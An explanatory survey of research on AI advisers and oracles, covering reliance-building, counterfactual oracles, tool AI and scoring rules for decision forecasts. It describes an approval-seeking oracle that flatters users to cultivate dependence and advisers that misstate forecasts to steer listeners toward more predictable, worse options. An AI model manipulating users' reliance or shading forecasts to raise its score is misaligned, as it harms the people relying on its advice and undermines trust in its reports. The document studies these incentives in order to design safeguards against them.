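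Workers used the AI's advice more often for paintings, cities and incomes, and human advice more often for sarcasm, which most of them thought people were better at detecting. But once they decided to use advice, its source made little difference to how much they changed their answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore separately model whether people use advice and how much they use it. This fits the pension experiment with South Korean employees, most of whom moved only partway toward the AI's recommendation.

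### Trials of chatbot advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the chatbot GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. The figure was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Following the advice didn't appear to improve people's well-being.

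An adviser shouldn't set θ to 0.75 on this evidence. People were reporting on themselves, and some of them might have done the same thing without the chatbot. If half would have done so anyway, the share who act as advised in the mixed model is θ + (1 − θ) × 0.5, which equals 75% when θ is 0.5. If three quarters would have done so anyway, θ could be zero. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note the same difficulty in estimating adherence from past records, since nobody can tell whether a person was following the advice when it matched their usual choice.

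To measure the influence of advice, researchers have to randomize what advice people get, or whether they get any. The charity experiment by Maier and colleagues and the pension experiment both did this, and found much less influence than a figure of 75% would suggest. The results don't conflict, because a chatbot that mostly suggests what people already want to do could have high reported adherence and still change very little.

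Advice can still affect what people spend. Gorodnichenko and Heil (*What Would Jeeves Do?*, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. They randomly assigned people to receive information about past inflation, talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes, do both, or do neither. Most people asked the AI about their household budgets, and it generally advised them to cut back. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected both their planned and their actual spending. It barely changed their understanding of economic concepts or how uncertain they felt, so they apparently came away with an idea of what to do without learning much about the reasons for it.

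The effect of advice also depends on how a chatbot presents it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States on four common biases, such as reluctance to abandon a project after spending money on it. Some participants saw AI advice automatically, some had to click for it, some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect, and some had no AI. The AI could reduce bias, but the size of the reduction depended on the AI's design and on the bias. How often people follow one chatbot's advice may therefore differ from how often the same people follow another's.

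### When advice changes future reliance

Adherence can also change over time. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 68,000 prompts and found that people increasingly asked chatbots to settle subjective personal questions between 2023 and 2026. In a smaller study of 52 people's own chat records, participants often hadn't realised they were doing this and were unhappy when they saw it.

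Grand-Clément and Pauphilet doubted that anyone could solve complex problems in which recommendations and adherence affect each other. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, makes the problem manageable by reducing it to one number and two kinds of message. The number is *reliance*, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It plays the same role as θ, but the adviser's messages can change it:

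next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance).

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way without help.

In the model, the adviser is an oracle that receives a reward whenever the user approves of its message. Each round, it can *answer* as helpfully as possible, which builds no reliance, or *cultivate* reliance by sending a slightly less useful message, such as one that flatters the user. Cultivating loses some approval in the current round, but Oberman assumes that people who already defer to the oracle question it less and rate the same answer more highly, so greater reliance increases approval in every later round.

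In the main example, reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade during a session. Cultivating costs 0.1 points of approval and raises reliance by 0.01, and each 0.01 of reliance adds 0.01 points of approval per round. The oracle values each round's approval at 95% of the previous round's. If it cultivates in the first round of a 15-round session, it gains

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097 points

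over the other 14 rounds, which is less than the 0.1 it gave up. In a 16-round session it gains 0.102, so cultivating becomes worthwhile. The best oracle therefore never cultivates in 15 rounds but does in 16.

The change at the sixteenth round is small. Only the first message gains more points than it loses, so the oracle cultivates once and reliance reaches 1%. The figure of sixteen also depends on invented values. If cultivating lost the oracle 0.05 points instead of 0.1, it would be worthwhile in sessions of seven rounds. The result for long relationships is more important. If the same conversation never ended, the best oracle would cultivate for 64 rounds and raise reliance to about 47%. If it valued each round at 99% of the previous one, it would continue until reliance reached about 90%.

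Whether an adviser should try to raise adherence depends on what it is trying to achieve. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet find that higher adherence never makes the best outcome worse, and take this as a reason to increase it, but their adviser tries to get the best results for the listener. Oberman's oracle tries to win approval. In Oberman's example, the person values a hard task and would always choose it without the oracle, but the oracle's messages direct them to an easy task they don't value, so relying on it more makes them worse off.

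Reliance doesn't always grow with use. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who saw advice constantly were less likely to adopt it. *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025) models patients whose capacity for treatment drops each time they follow a recommendation, which makes them temporarily less likely to follow the next one. An adviser to such patients should save demanding recommendations for when they matter most. Oberman's equation describes reliance on a convenient assistant better than adherence to a demanding course of treatment.

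The model also leaves out people who learn from advice without following it. A driver who hears an unexpected instruction might infer there is traffic ahead and choose a third route.

### A cap on influence and a memory reset

Developers cannot prove an oracle safe before release by checking that no single message can change behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. Oberman shows that every message passes this test, because reliance is defined as the share of behaviour that follows the messages. A user who ignores the oracle at launch may depend on it later, even though the oracle passed the test at every step.

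A *cap* is an outside limit that keeps reliance on the oracle below a fixed level, however the conversation goes. This protects what people can achieve. In the example with the hard and easy tasks, a 5% cap ensures that the person can still do the hard task at least 95% of the time.

Oberman's general guarantee is much weaker for problems with lasting consequences. If people value each round at 95% of the previous one, it guarantees nothing unless the cap on reliance is below 5%. A cap of 1% limits the loss to a fifth of the total value at stake. A cap also doesn't stop the oracle from building reliance up to the limit, and it doesn't undo harm. If a hostile oracle pushes a person in every round toward a bad situation they can't leave, and reliance is at a cap of 5%, the chance that they are trapped after 50 rounds is 92%.

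A *reset* returns reliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds, for example by wiping the assistant's memory. If resets are frequent enough, the oracle never makes up what it loses by cultivating reliance, so it does better not to start. In the main example, a reset every 15 rounds is frequent enough. But resets don't limit how much influence an oracle could gain within a session. If each message could raise reliance ten times as fast, an oracle that cultivated it anyway could bring it to 77% by the fifteenth round.

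Wiping the assistant's memory may also fail to reset the user's reliance on it, because people keep their habits and trust when the assistant forgets them. If the next session starts with high reliance, the assistant still has a lot of influence, even if it has little reason to seek more.

Both safeguards make the assistant less useful. A cap limits good advice as well as bad, and a reset deletes information that could have helped the user. Neither restores skills that people have lost through disuse. A driver who stopped relying on turn-by-turn directions after a year would choose her own routes again, but she might no longer know the roads.

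## An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

A cap or a memory reset limits an oracle's influence, but the oracle can still score higher by changing what its user does. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed removing that incentive with a *counterfactual oracle*, which is scored only on answers that nobody reads. This builds the fixed-policy assumption into the oracle, because the highest-scoring answer describes what people would do if they had heard nothing.

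After the oracle has answered, a random device occasionally triggers an *erasure*. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores it. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero, and the operators end its session before they read the answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls these two cases "reward mode" and "read mode". The oracle can influence the world only in read mode, when it has no reason to because its reward is zero whatever happens.

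### The reward formula

Let F be the quantity the operators ask about, o the oracle's answer and S(F, o) its score under a proper scoring rule. The indicator I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

Suppose the device erases 1% of answers. The oracle's average reward is then

0.01 × (average score when nobody reads the answer) + 0.99 × 0.

The second term is zero whatever the oracle answers, so only the first can affect which answer is best. The first term covers the cases where the answer o is erased before anyone reads it, so o can't change F. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only under this condition. The best answer is therefore the average value of F given an erasure, written E(F | E). The factor of 0.01 shrinks every reward equally, so it doesn't change which answer earns the most.

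In the hurricane example, suppose the mayor keeps everyone at home unless a forecast prompts an evacuation. When the oracle's answer is erased, everyone stays home and the chance of heavy casualties is 0.40, whatever the answer was. The oracle should therefore report 0.40 whether the mayor is stubborn, jumpy or gradual. Unlike a forecaster whose published forecasts are scored, it gains nothing by adjusting the number to make the outcome easier to predict.

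The answer still depends on what the mayor does without a forecast, and would be lower if the town sometimes evacuated anyway.

A later version of the design needs no reward function and uses a system that learns to predict the next item in a series from past observations and its own past predictions. Whenever the operators hide a prediction, they add a special symbol to the record. The system always predicts what would come next if that symbol had just appeared, even when people are about to read the prediction. As long as no hidden prediction leaks, what follows the symbol can't depend on the prediction. The operators can also ask for a prediction without the symbol and compare the two. For the gradual mayor, the system might give 0.40 with the symbol and the self-consistent 0.29 without it, which would show how much difference reading the forecast makes.

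### A warning or a forecast

If the jumpy mayor reads a risk of 0.40, the town evacuates and the risk falls to 0.02. The forecast was wrong, but it still worked as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want self-defeating predictions.

The hospital director deciding how many beds to staff needs to know the risk after the mayor has reacted to the answer. With the jumpy mayor, the director would prepare for a risk of 0.40 when the real risk was 0.02. The gradual mayor would evacuate with probability 0.40 after reading the answer, which makes the real risk about 0.25.

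Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this kind of error in a small experiment. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, which would earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0 if nobody saw the prediction. If investors and customers saw it, a company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted one. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6, while a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones didn't, and more training wouldn't have helped.

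The warning also works only because the mayor would choose the dangerous option without a forecast. Suppose the town has a standing rule to evacuate unless the mayor cancels. With no forecast, everyone leaves, so the oracle reports 0.02. A mayor who misreads this, as a hospital could misread the pneumonia score, will cancel the evacuation.

Each erasure also withholds a warning. Over 1,000 storms, a 1% erasure rate would leave ten towns with jumpy mayors uninformed, and about four of them would suffer heavy casualties, compared with an expected 0.2 if they had read the forecast. Erasing one answer in a thousand would do less harm, but the oracle would then have only one storm in a thousand to learn from. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning, so no real town loses its forecast. But the operators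 then have no real unread cases to check the model against.

The operators must also be able to score the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

### Asking again

A mayor with a hurricane approaching is unlikely to accept a missing forecast calmly. Suppose the jumpy mayor always responds to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, which also has a 1% erasure rate, and gives up if that answer disappears as well. The second oracle reports 0.40. In 99% of cases the mayor reads this and evacuates, so after the first erasure the chance of heavy casualties is

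0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0238.

The first oracle's best answer is now about 0.024 instead of 0.40. In the 99% of storms when the mayor reads it, the town stays and faces a risk of 0.40. The second question protects the town in a few storms but removes its warning in nearly all the others.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Asking again isn't always harmful. If someone will succeed unless an oracle predicts failure, both oracles can predict success and be right. But the operators would have to know in advance whether a question was safe to repeat.

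The rule is also hard to enforce. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect operators to want every question answered, and to ask again in different words or break a question into parts. The answers to related questions can then reveal what the erasure was supposed to hide.

In the online discussion of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the design, a reader suggested telling the oracle to assume that all its future answers will also go unread. The mayor could then ask as often as necessary. Armstrong replied that every answer would then depend on a very unlikely world in which the questioner is very frustrated. With a 1% erasure rate, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million, and a mayor who has just lost three forecasts may not behave like one who never asked. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer and keep the ban.

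Making unread answers rarer can create a different problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking a model to predict a world in which people ignore its output. People seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something very odd has happened in that world. The paper suggests that people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain result. An unlikely draw would then be enough to explain why nobody read the answer.

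If erasures are very rare, seeing one is evidence of tampering. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that somebody has rigged the generator to produce erasures. If erasures happen by chance 1% of the time, an erasure is almost certainly due to chance. If they happen by chance one time in a million, rigging is ten times as likely an explanation, so the oracle's best answer describes a world in which somebody has rigged the generator. An erasure rate of around 1% therefore seems safer than a minute one, even though it means losing more warnings.

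### Several oracles at once

The mayor might also consult an oracle that belongs to someone else. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its forecast, but it has to allow for people reading the other oracle's forecast.

Suppose the gradual mayor has two oracles, A and B, and relies on one whenever the other's answer is erased. If we ignore the rare storms in which both answers are erased, A's best answer is 0.40 − 0.38 × (B's answer), and B's is 0.40 − 0.38 × (A's answer). Both equations hold only if each oracle reports 0.29. A single oracle could have given this same self-consistent answer without any erasures, so adding the second oracle defeats their purpose.

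With the jumpy mayor, the two oracles can settle on opposite answers. If A reports 0.40, a mayor who sees only A's answer evacuates, so B should report 0.02. If B reports 0.02, a mayor who sees only B's answer stays, so A should report 0.40. Each number is correct for the storms in which the mayor doesn't read it, but a mayor who reads both learns very little.

When forecasts can be self-fulfilling, as with forecasts of rising or falling prices, a pair of oracles could settle on any of several answers. Rubi and Johannes point out that the pair in effect searches for a self-fulfilling forecast, which the design was supposed to prevent. With many oracles, hiding one answer hardly changes what people know, so each oracle is effectively an ordinary one.

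A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* traces the problem to oracles that don't share a random number generator. The owners could coordinate so that a single draw erases every oracle's answer at once. A and B would then both report 0.40 again. But competing companies would have to agree to this, and every erasure would leave the town without any forecast.

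Another approach is to have the oracle predict a world without oracles. Rubi and Johannes note that people in such a world would have good reason to build an oracle, so the prediction would have to suppose that building one is impossible. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly concludes that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AI systems at all. Nobody knows how to train an oracle for this, because no developer can observe how events turn out in a world where oracles can't exist. The answers would also be less useful. People in a world without AI might still do good research on AI safety, but they would have little to offer on how to delay powerful AI.

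Rubi and Johannes also suggest that the oracle answer as if people will read a simpler forecast instead of its own. If the simple forecast is always 0.10, the gradual mayor evacuates one time in ten, and the oracle reports 0.362. This looks more practical than the other proposals, because the operators could publish the simple forecast on the occasions they score, and a mayor who has some forecast is less likely to look for another.

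### What unread answers can teach

So far we have assumed that the oracle gives the answer with the best expected score. A real system might learn to do something else that scored equally well in training.

The easiest way to train an oracle is on historical records, where the outcomes are already known. The oracle's forecasts had no effect on those outcomes, so a model that predicts what happens if nobody reads its answer would fit the records as well as one that predicts what happens once people do. The two would differ only when people started reading their answers. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its own predictions, and they think training is unlikely to produce one by default. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also finds that such data neither rewards nor penalises a model for taking its own effect into account.

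Erasures during real use do supply some evidence, because they include storms in which a forecast would have mattered. A model that reports the gradual mayor's self-consistent 0.29 has an average Brier penalty of 0.252 on unread forecasts, compared with 0.240 for a model that reports 0.40. Distinguishing that difference from chance would take roughly 300 erasures, or about 30,000 storms at a 1% erasure rate. A system that answers many kinds of question could learn faster, because answering as if nobody will read the answer is right for all of them.

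Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already given a reason to expect a system that learned from unread answers to behave the same way when people read them. His *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a closely related method, in which the operators choose the training cases at random, and only after the system has answered. If the system can't predict which cases they will choose, it can't treat the two kinds of case differently, so its answers must be as good on average when people read them as when they don't. The operators would lose this guarantee if they erased only forecasts of weak storms so that towns in danger still got theirs.

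The guarantee is also weak for rare mistakes. If the oracle makes a disastrous error in one storm in 10,000, erasing 1% of its answers will catch that error about once in a million storms.

Random selection also doesn't ensure that the system optimizes only its current score. If it also optimized later scores, it could use the answers people read to make future storms, or future questions, easier to predict. Armstrong replied that the designers choose the reward and can define it separately for each question. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* answers that training may produce a system that pursues something other than the reward its designers chose, and says that calling the design safe is wrong or misleading. Rubi and Johannes think that ordinary training could plausibly produce a system that optimizes only for the current question,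 but that current methods can't guarantee this or test for it.

### The wrong world

Heitzig objects that the oracle's answer describes the wrong world, one in which nobody reads it. This objection applies even if training succeeds and the mayor has only one oracle. People who have read the answer can't keep assuming they will never learn it, and they knew when they asked that they would read it.

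In Heitzig's numerical version of the startup founder example, the company has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, so a counterfactual oracle would report 0.4. But once the founder and her investors have read that number, the chance falls to about 0.31. Reading the prediction has made it inaccurate and reduced the company's chance of success.

The objection is much weaker in the mayor's case. If nobody reads the forecast, the town stays at home, and the mayor can still choose to keep it there after reading the forecast. So "0.40 if you stay" remains true once the mayor has read it, provided that the forecast affects casualties only through the evacuation. The founder has no similar option, because her investors have already heard and she cannot undo that. A counterfactual oracle suits questions about what happens if people carry on as they are, as long as they still can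 once they have the answer.

Heitzig, who wants the oracle to report a set of values that allows for the report's own effect, directs the objection partly at Scientist AI, a project to build an AI system that predicts without pursuing goals. The objection doesn't fit the project's current design very well. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) draw on Armstrong and O'Rourke's work, but they ask how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular number as its answer, and repeat the question for different numbers. They don't ask the system to suppose that its answer is deleted. If someone then hears one of those numbers, the estimate for that number describes their situation. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure that such estimates are accurate.

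## A separate forecast for each option

A counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody has read its answer. An adviser can avoid this by giving a separate forecast for each option, such as the mayor's 0.40 for staying and 0.02 for evacuating, and letting the listener pick the option with the best forecast. But people can later check only the forecast for the option the listener chose, and an adviser rewarded for accuracy can exploit that.

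### Tool AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part of his critique about *tool AI*, a design he thought the institute had neglected. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes, displays the best one and lets the driver follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

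Karnofsky thought that a tool and an agent could share most of their code. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user a summary of the calculation, including the likely results and other actions that scored well. Because the tool has no instruction to bring about any outcome, he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

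Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year that "show the user a summary" is far easier to say in English than to write as a program. The program has to select one summary from a huge number of possible ones. If it selects for accurate predictions, it can make them accurate by changing what the user does. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will soon die whatever he does. He believes it and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

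In the comments on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reader asked what the tool would predict. It could predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the program displays that action on the screen. These predictions are the same only if displaying the action leads people to carry it out and has no other effect.

### When each forecast stays correct

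Boeken and colleagues made this condition precise. They call an outcome *forecast-invariant* if, once we know which action the listener took, the announcement makes no further difference to its probability:

chance of the outcome, given the action and the announcement = chance of the outcome, given the action.

This holds if the announcement affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome, as the scandal did in the market on firing a chief executive. Each action then has exactly one correct forecast, whatever the listener does.

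In Boeken and colleagues' Covid example, policy makers hear a forecast for each option and impose distancing, and few cases follow. The forecast of many cases without distancing is correct, although nothing ever confirms it. The researchers therefore call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about every action the listener might take after hearing it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the actions the listener certainly won't take.

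Forecasting each option separately can still fail if the public reacts to the forecast itself. Suppose that without a distancing order, the chance of many cases is 0.9 if the public stays calm. If the adviser publishes a figure above 0.5 for "no order", frightened people stay at home anyway, and the chance falls to 0.3. If it publishes 0.5 or lower, people stay calm and the chance remains 0.9. No forecast for that option can be correct, even though the adviser has specified what the government does.

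Morale can create the opposite problem. A climbing party might have a 60% chance of success on the north ridge if told its chance is at least 50%, and a 40% chance if told a lower figure. Either 40% or 60% would then be a correct forecast for the north ridge. If the party's chance on the south ridge is 50% whatever it is told, the adviser's choice between two truthful answers also decides which ridge the party climbs.

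An adviser can sometimes restore the condition by describing the options in more detail. In the panic example, it could give one forecast for each combination of a government order and a number of people staying at home. Boeken and colleagues allow for this, because their "action" can include several variables. But a government can't choose how many people will stay at home out of fear, so even with a correct forecast for each combination, it still wouldn't know what an order would achieve.

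*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast of how lunch would go at each nearby restaurant but hasn't said what he would order there. The adviser's prediction that he won't enjoy a restaurant might lead him to order something cheap. Forecasting every dish separately would prevent this, but the list could be enormous.

The diner can search a long list by halves. He asks how lunch would go if he chose from one half and how it would go if he chose from the other, keeps the better half, and repeats. With 1,024 dishes this takes ten comparisons. Hudson also describes a shortcut, in which a forecaster predicts which dish the diner will end up choosing, and the diner then compares that dish with all the others taken together. Both methods require forecasters who have no reason to mislead him at any step, and ordinary scoring rules don't ensure that.

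### Why an adviser might talk down the best option

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published the standard example in 2010. In it, a company chooses between project A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and project B, which succeeds with probability 0.25. The company always chooses the project with the higher forecast. It pays the adviser by the *logarithmic score*, the natural logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened. This score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

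If the adviser is honest, the company chooses A, and the average score is

0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If the adviser says that A has only a 20% chance and tells the truth about B, the company chooses B. The average score is then

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie earns the adviser more and halves the company's chance of success. B gives a better score because a project that fails three times in four is easier to predict than one that fails half the time. The Brier score has the same flaw, with an average penalty of 0.25 for honesty and 0.19 for the lie. The adviser's record will also look excellent, because the company only tests the forecast for B, which was true.

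The mayor's adviser has no incentive to favor the worse option. Evacuation is both safer and easier to predict than staying, so the adviser's score improves if the town leaves. A good score and good advice conflict only when the better option is less predictable.

Hudson describes a hospital where that happens. Some patients have a 90% risk of dying without extra care and a 20% risk with it, and the hospital gives extra care to anyone whose predicted risk is above 70%. If the adviser gives a single figure, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70%, because it is the highest figure that doesn't trigger extra care and so the closest to the 90% risk that results. Giving a figure for each treatment doesn't solve the problem. The honest pair of 90% and 20% leads to extra care and an average Brier penalty of 0.16. If the adviser instead reports 90% without extra care and 95% with it, the hospital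 withholds the care and 90 of every 100 such patients die instead of 20, but the adviser's average penalty falls to 0.09.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule can solve this problem if the listener always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the payment depends on how much probability the adviser gave to what happened, not on whether the outcome was good. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an example in which the best action leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability, and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under one common form of the Brier score, the adviser earns 1 for recommending the bad action and 0.25 for recommending the best one.

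If the company doesn't always take the option with the best forecast, the adviser may even misstate the forecast for the option the company takes. Suppose A is the company's usual project, and it switches to B only if B's forecast is at least 35%. With honest forecasts, the company chooses A and the adviser's Brier penalty is 0.25. If the adviser announces 35% for B, the company switches and the penalty falls to 0.1975, even though the forecast is ten points too high. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can avoid this kind of problem under every possible response policy. The adviser can still forecast each option correctly without knowing how the listener will respond, but the listener has to take that response into account in order to reward honesty.

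*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes another temptation, which arises when a manager pays experts for improving on the current forecast. The manager is choosing between two developers. The current forecasts give the first a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and the second an 80% chance. An expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the manager hires the second developer, the expert earns nothing, because that forecast was already right. So the expert raises the first developer's forecast to 70% and lowers the second's to below 70%. The manager then hires the first developer, and the expert collects a reward for improving that forecast.

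These problems disappear if the listener can later find out how every option would have turned out. A family choosing between two beaches can check whether it rained at both. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) uses this idea to score a recommendation, whether or not the listener follows it, against an outcome that doesn't depend on the listener's choice. A company that chose project B can't check in the same way how project A would have turned out.

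### Five ways to pay the adviser

The table compares what the adviser earns on average by being honest with what it earns by saying project A is only 20% likely to succeed. Units differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| How the company pays | Honest | Talks down A |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | −0.693 | −0.562 |
| Logarithmic score divided by the chance of choosing that project | −1.255 | −1.479 |
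| 1% of the value of the project, where success is worth $1 million | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Value of the project (1 or 0) plus 0.2 × an accuracy score | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Logarithmic score minus that of an honest rival | 0 | −0.223 |

All the alternatives to the ordinary score make honesty the better choice in this example, but each requires something else from the company.

### Trying every option sometimes

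Chen and colleagues would have the company choose at random, with some chance of taking each option, and divide the adviser's score by the probability of the option it took. Suppose it takes the better-looking project 90% of the time. If the adviser is honest, the average payment is

0.9 × (score for A / 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for B / 0.1) = score for A + score for B.

The probabilities cancel out, so the adviser gains nothing by changing them, and both forecasts count in full. Researchers used the same kind of weighting in the pneumonia example to make a few untreated patients represent many.

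Chen and colleagues also prove that the company needs the randomness if it wants to reward honesty about every option. If two advisers disagree only about a project that the company will never choose, no outcome can show which of them is right. The one who expects to earn less could therefore do at least as well by copying the other's report.

The obvious drawback is that the company sometimes has to take the worse option, which in the example lowers its chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager's promise to hire the slower developer now and then isn't credible, and a mayor could hardly keep a town at home in a hurricane to test a forecast.

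Making the bad choice rarer makes the payments larger. If the company takes B one time in a thousand, it has to multiply the score by 1,000 when it does. If the payment for each project could reach $100 before this multiplication, and the company can afford to pay $2,000, every project needs at least a 5% chance of being chosen. With ten projects, the best one can have a chance of at most 55%, and with more than twenty, the company can't afford the method. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and that an AI system would need a huge amount of training data to learn from options that people almost never take.

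Boeken and colleagues propose another method for companies that make many similar decisions. The average Brier penalty has two parts:

(forecast − true chance)² + true chance × (1 − true chance).

An adviser can reduce the part of the penalty that comes from error by being honest, but can reduce the part that comes from unpredictability only by steering the listener to another option. If the company has at least two results for each option it takes, it can estimate the adviser's error separately from the unpredictability and base the adviser's pay on that estimate. An honest adviser then has an average penalty of zero whether the company takes A or B. But an adviser who talks down A so the company takes B, and tells the truth about B, also has an average penalty of zero. The method therefore removes the reward for lying about A but doesn't penalize the lie. Because it needs repeated results,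 it could work for a bank with thousands of loans but not for a mayor facing one storm.

### Paying the adviser by results

Instead of randomising, a company can give the adviser a share of the profit, so that the adviser wants the company to choose the best project. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) study such *linear contracts* in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*. With a 1% share of a success worth $1 million, the adviser expects $5,000 if the company chooses A and $2,500 if it chooses B.

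But this payment doesn't reward accurate probabilities. An adviser who said 90% for A and 10% for B would earn just as much as an honest one, and the company might then build too large a factory. If a project can lose money, the adviser may also owe the company a share of the loss.

A small share also gives the adviser little reason to do research. Suppose a market study costs the adviser $30,000 and would raise the company's expected profit by $100,000. With a 10% share, the adviser gains only $10,000 from the study and won't pay for it. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a company that has one adviser and knows nothing about what research is possible or what it costs gets the best worst-case guarantee by giving away half the profit. A company that knew research was cheap could offer much less.

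In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show how the company can also learn what the chosen project is worth, by selling the adviser shares in it at rising prices. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds, the first share costs 1 cent, the second costs 2 cents, and so on. An adviser who recommends A buys shares until the price reaches 50 cents and expects to gain $12.25. An adviser who recommends B stops at 25 cents and expects to gain $3.00. So the adviser recommends A, and the number of shares it buys shows the company that A has a 50% chance of success.

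They also prove that if any such payment always makes the best recommendation worthwhile for the adviser, it can't give the adviser a definite reason to be honest about anything in the outcome beyond its average value to the company. A guaranteed gain of $500,000 and an even chance of $1 million or nothing have the same average, so the company couldn't rely on the adviser to say which it faced. Any extra reward for getting such details right would sometimes make the adviser prefer a predictable project to a better one.

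Boeken and colleagues found a way round this limit for a company whose options are never nearly equal in value. Put the company's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose it knows that any two options differ in average utility by more than some amount Δ. It can then pay

utility + Δ × accuracy score,

where the accuracy score also runs from 0 to 1. The accuracy bonus is always too small to make up for recommending a worse option. Projects A and B differ by 0.25, so the company could set Δ at 0.2. If the accuracy score is one minus the Brier penalty, an honest adviser earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 on average. An adviser who talks down A earns 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41.

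This rewards an accurate forecast for the option taken, but still not for the others. Δ is also hard to know, because a company that needs advice often has no idea how far apart its options are. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a gap may be a reasonable assumption for high-risk, high-reward choices, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign.

Paying an adviser by results also encourages honest forecasts only if the listener responds to them sensibly. If the gradual mayor evacuates with a probability equal to the forecast for staying, an adviser paid for the town's safety would announce a false 1.00 for staying to make evacuation certain. Under the best-response assumption, the adviser has no need to exaggerate, because the mayor evacuates on hearing the true forecasts of 0.40 for staying and 0.02 for evacuating.

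Someone also has to write down what the listener values. A company can use profit, but a mayor has to weigh deaths against the disruption of moving a whole town, and the developers of a powerful AI adviser would have to specify far more. Hudson points out that the method can fail if the outcome changes what listeners value or their ability to report it. Karnofsky liked that Google Maps had nothing to gain from what the driver did, and an AI system trained to maximise its users' results would lose that feature.

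All these payments are designed for an adviser who has no other interest in the decision. A builder asked whether to repair or replace a house may care more about the contract than about the fee for the advice. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules for advisers who do have such an interest.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters about every option and pay each one for being more accurate than the others. With two forecasters, the first one's reward is

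S₁ = s(p₁, o) − s(p₂, o),

where p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for the option that the listener takes, o is the outcome, and s is an ordinary proper scoring rule. The second forecaster's reward is the same amount with the opposite sign, so the two always add up to zero. With more than two, each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others.

In the example of the two projects, getting the company to switch from A to B raises an honest forecaster's logarithmic score by 0.131. But it raises an honest rival's score by the same amount, so the difference between their scores stays at zero and neither forecaster gains from making the outcome easier to predict.

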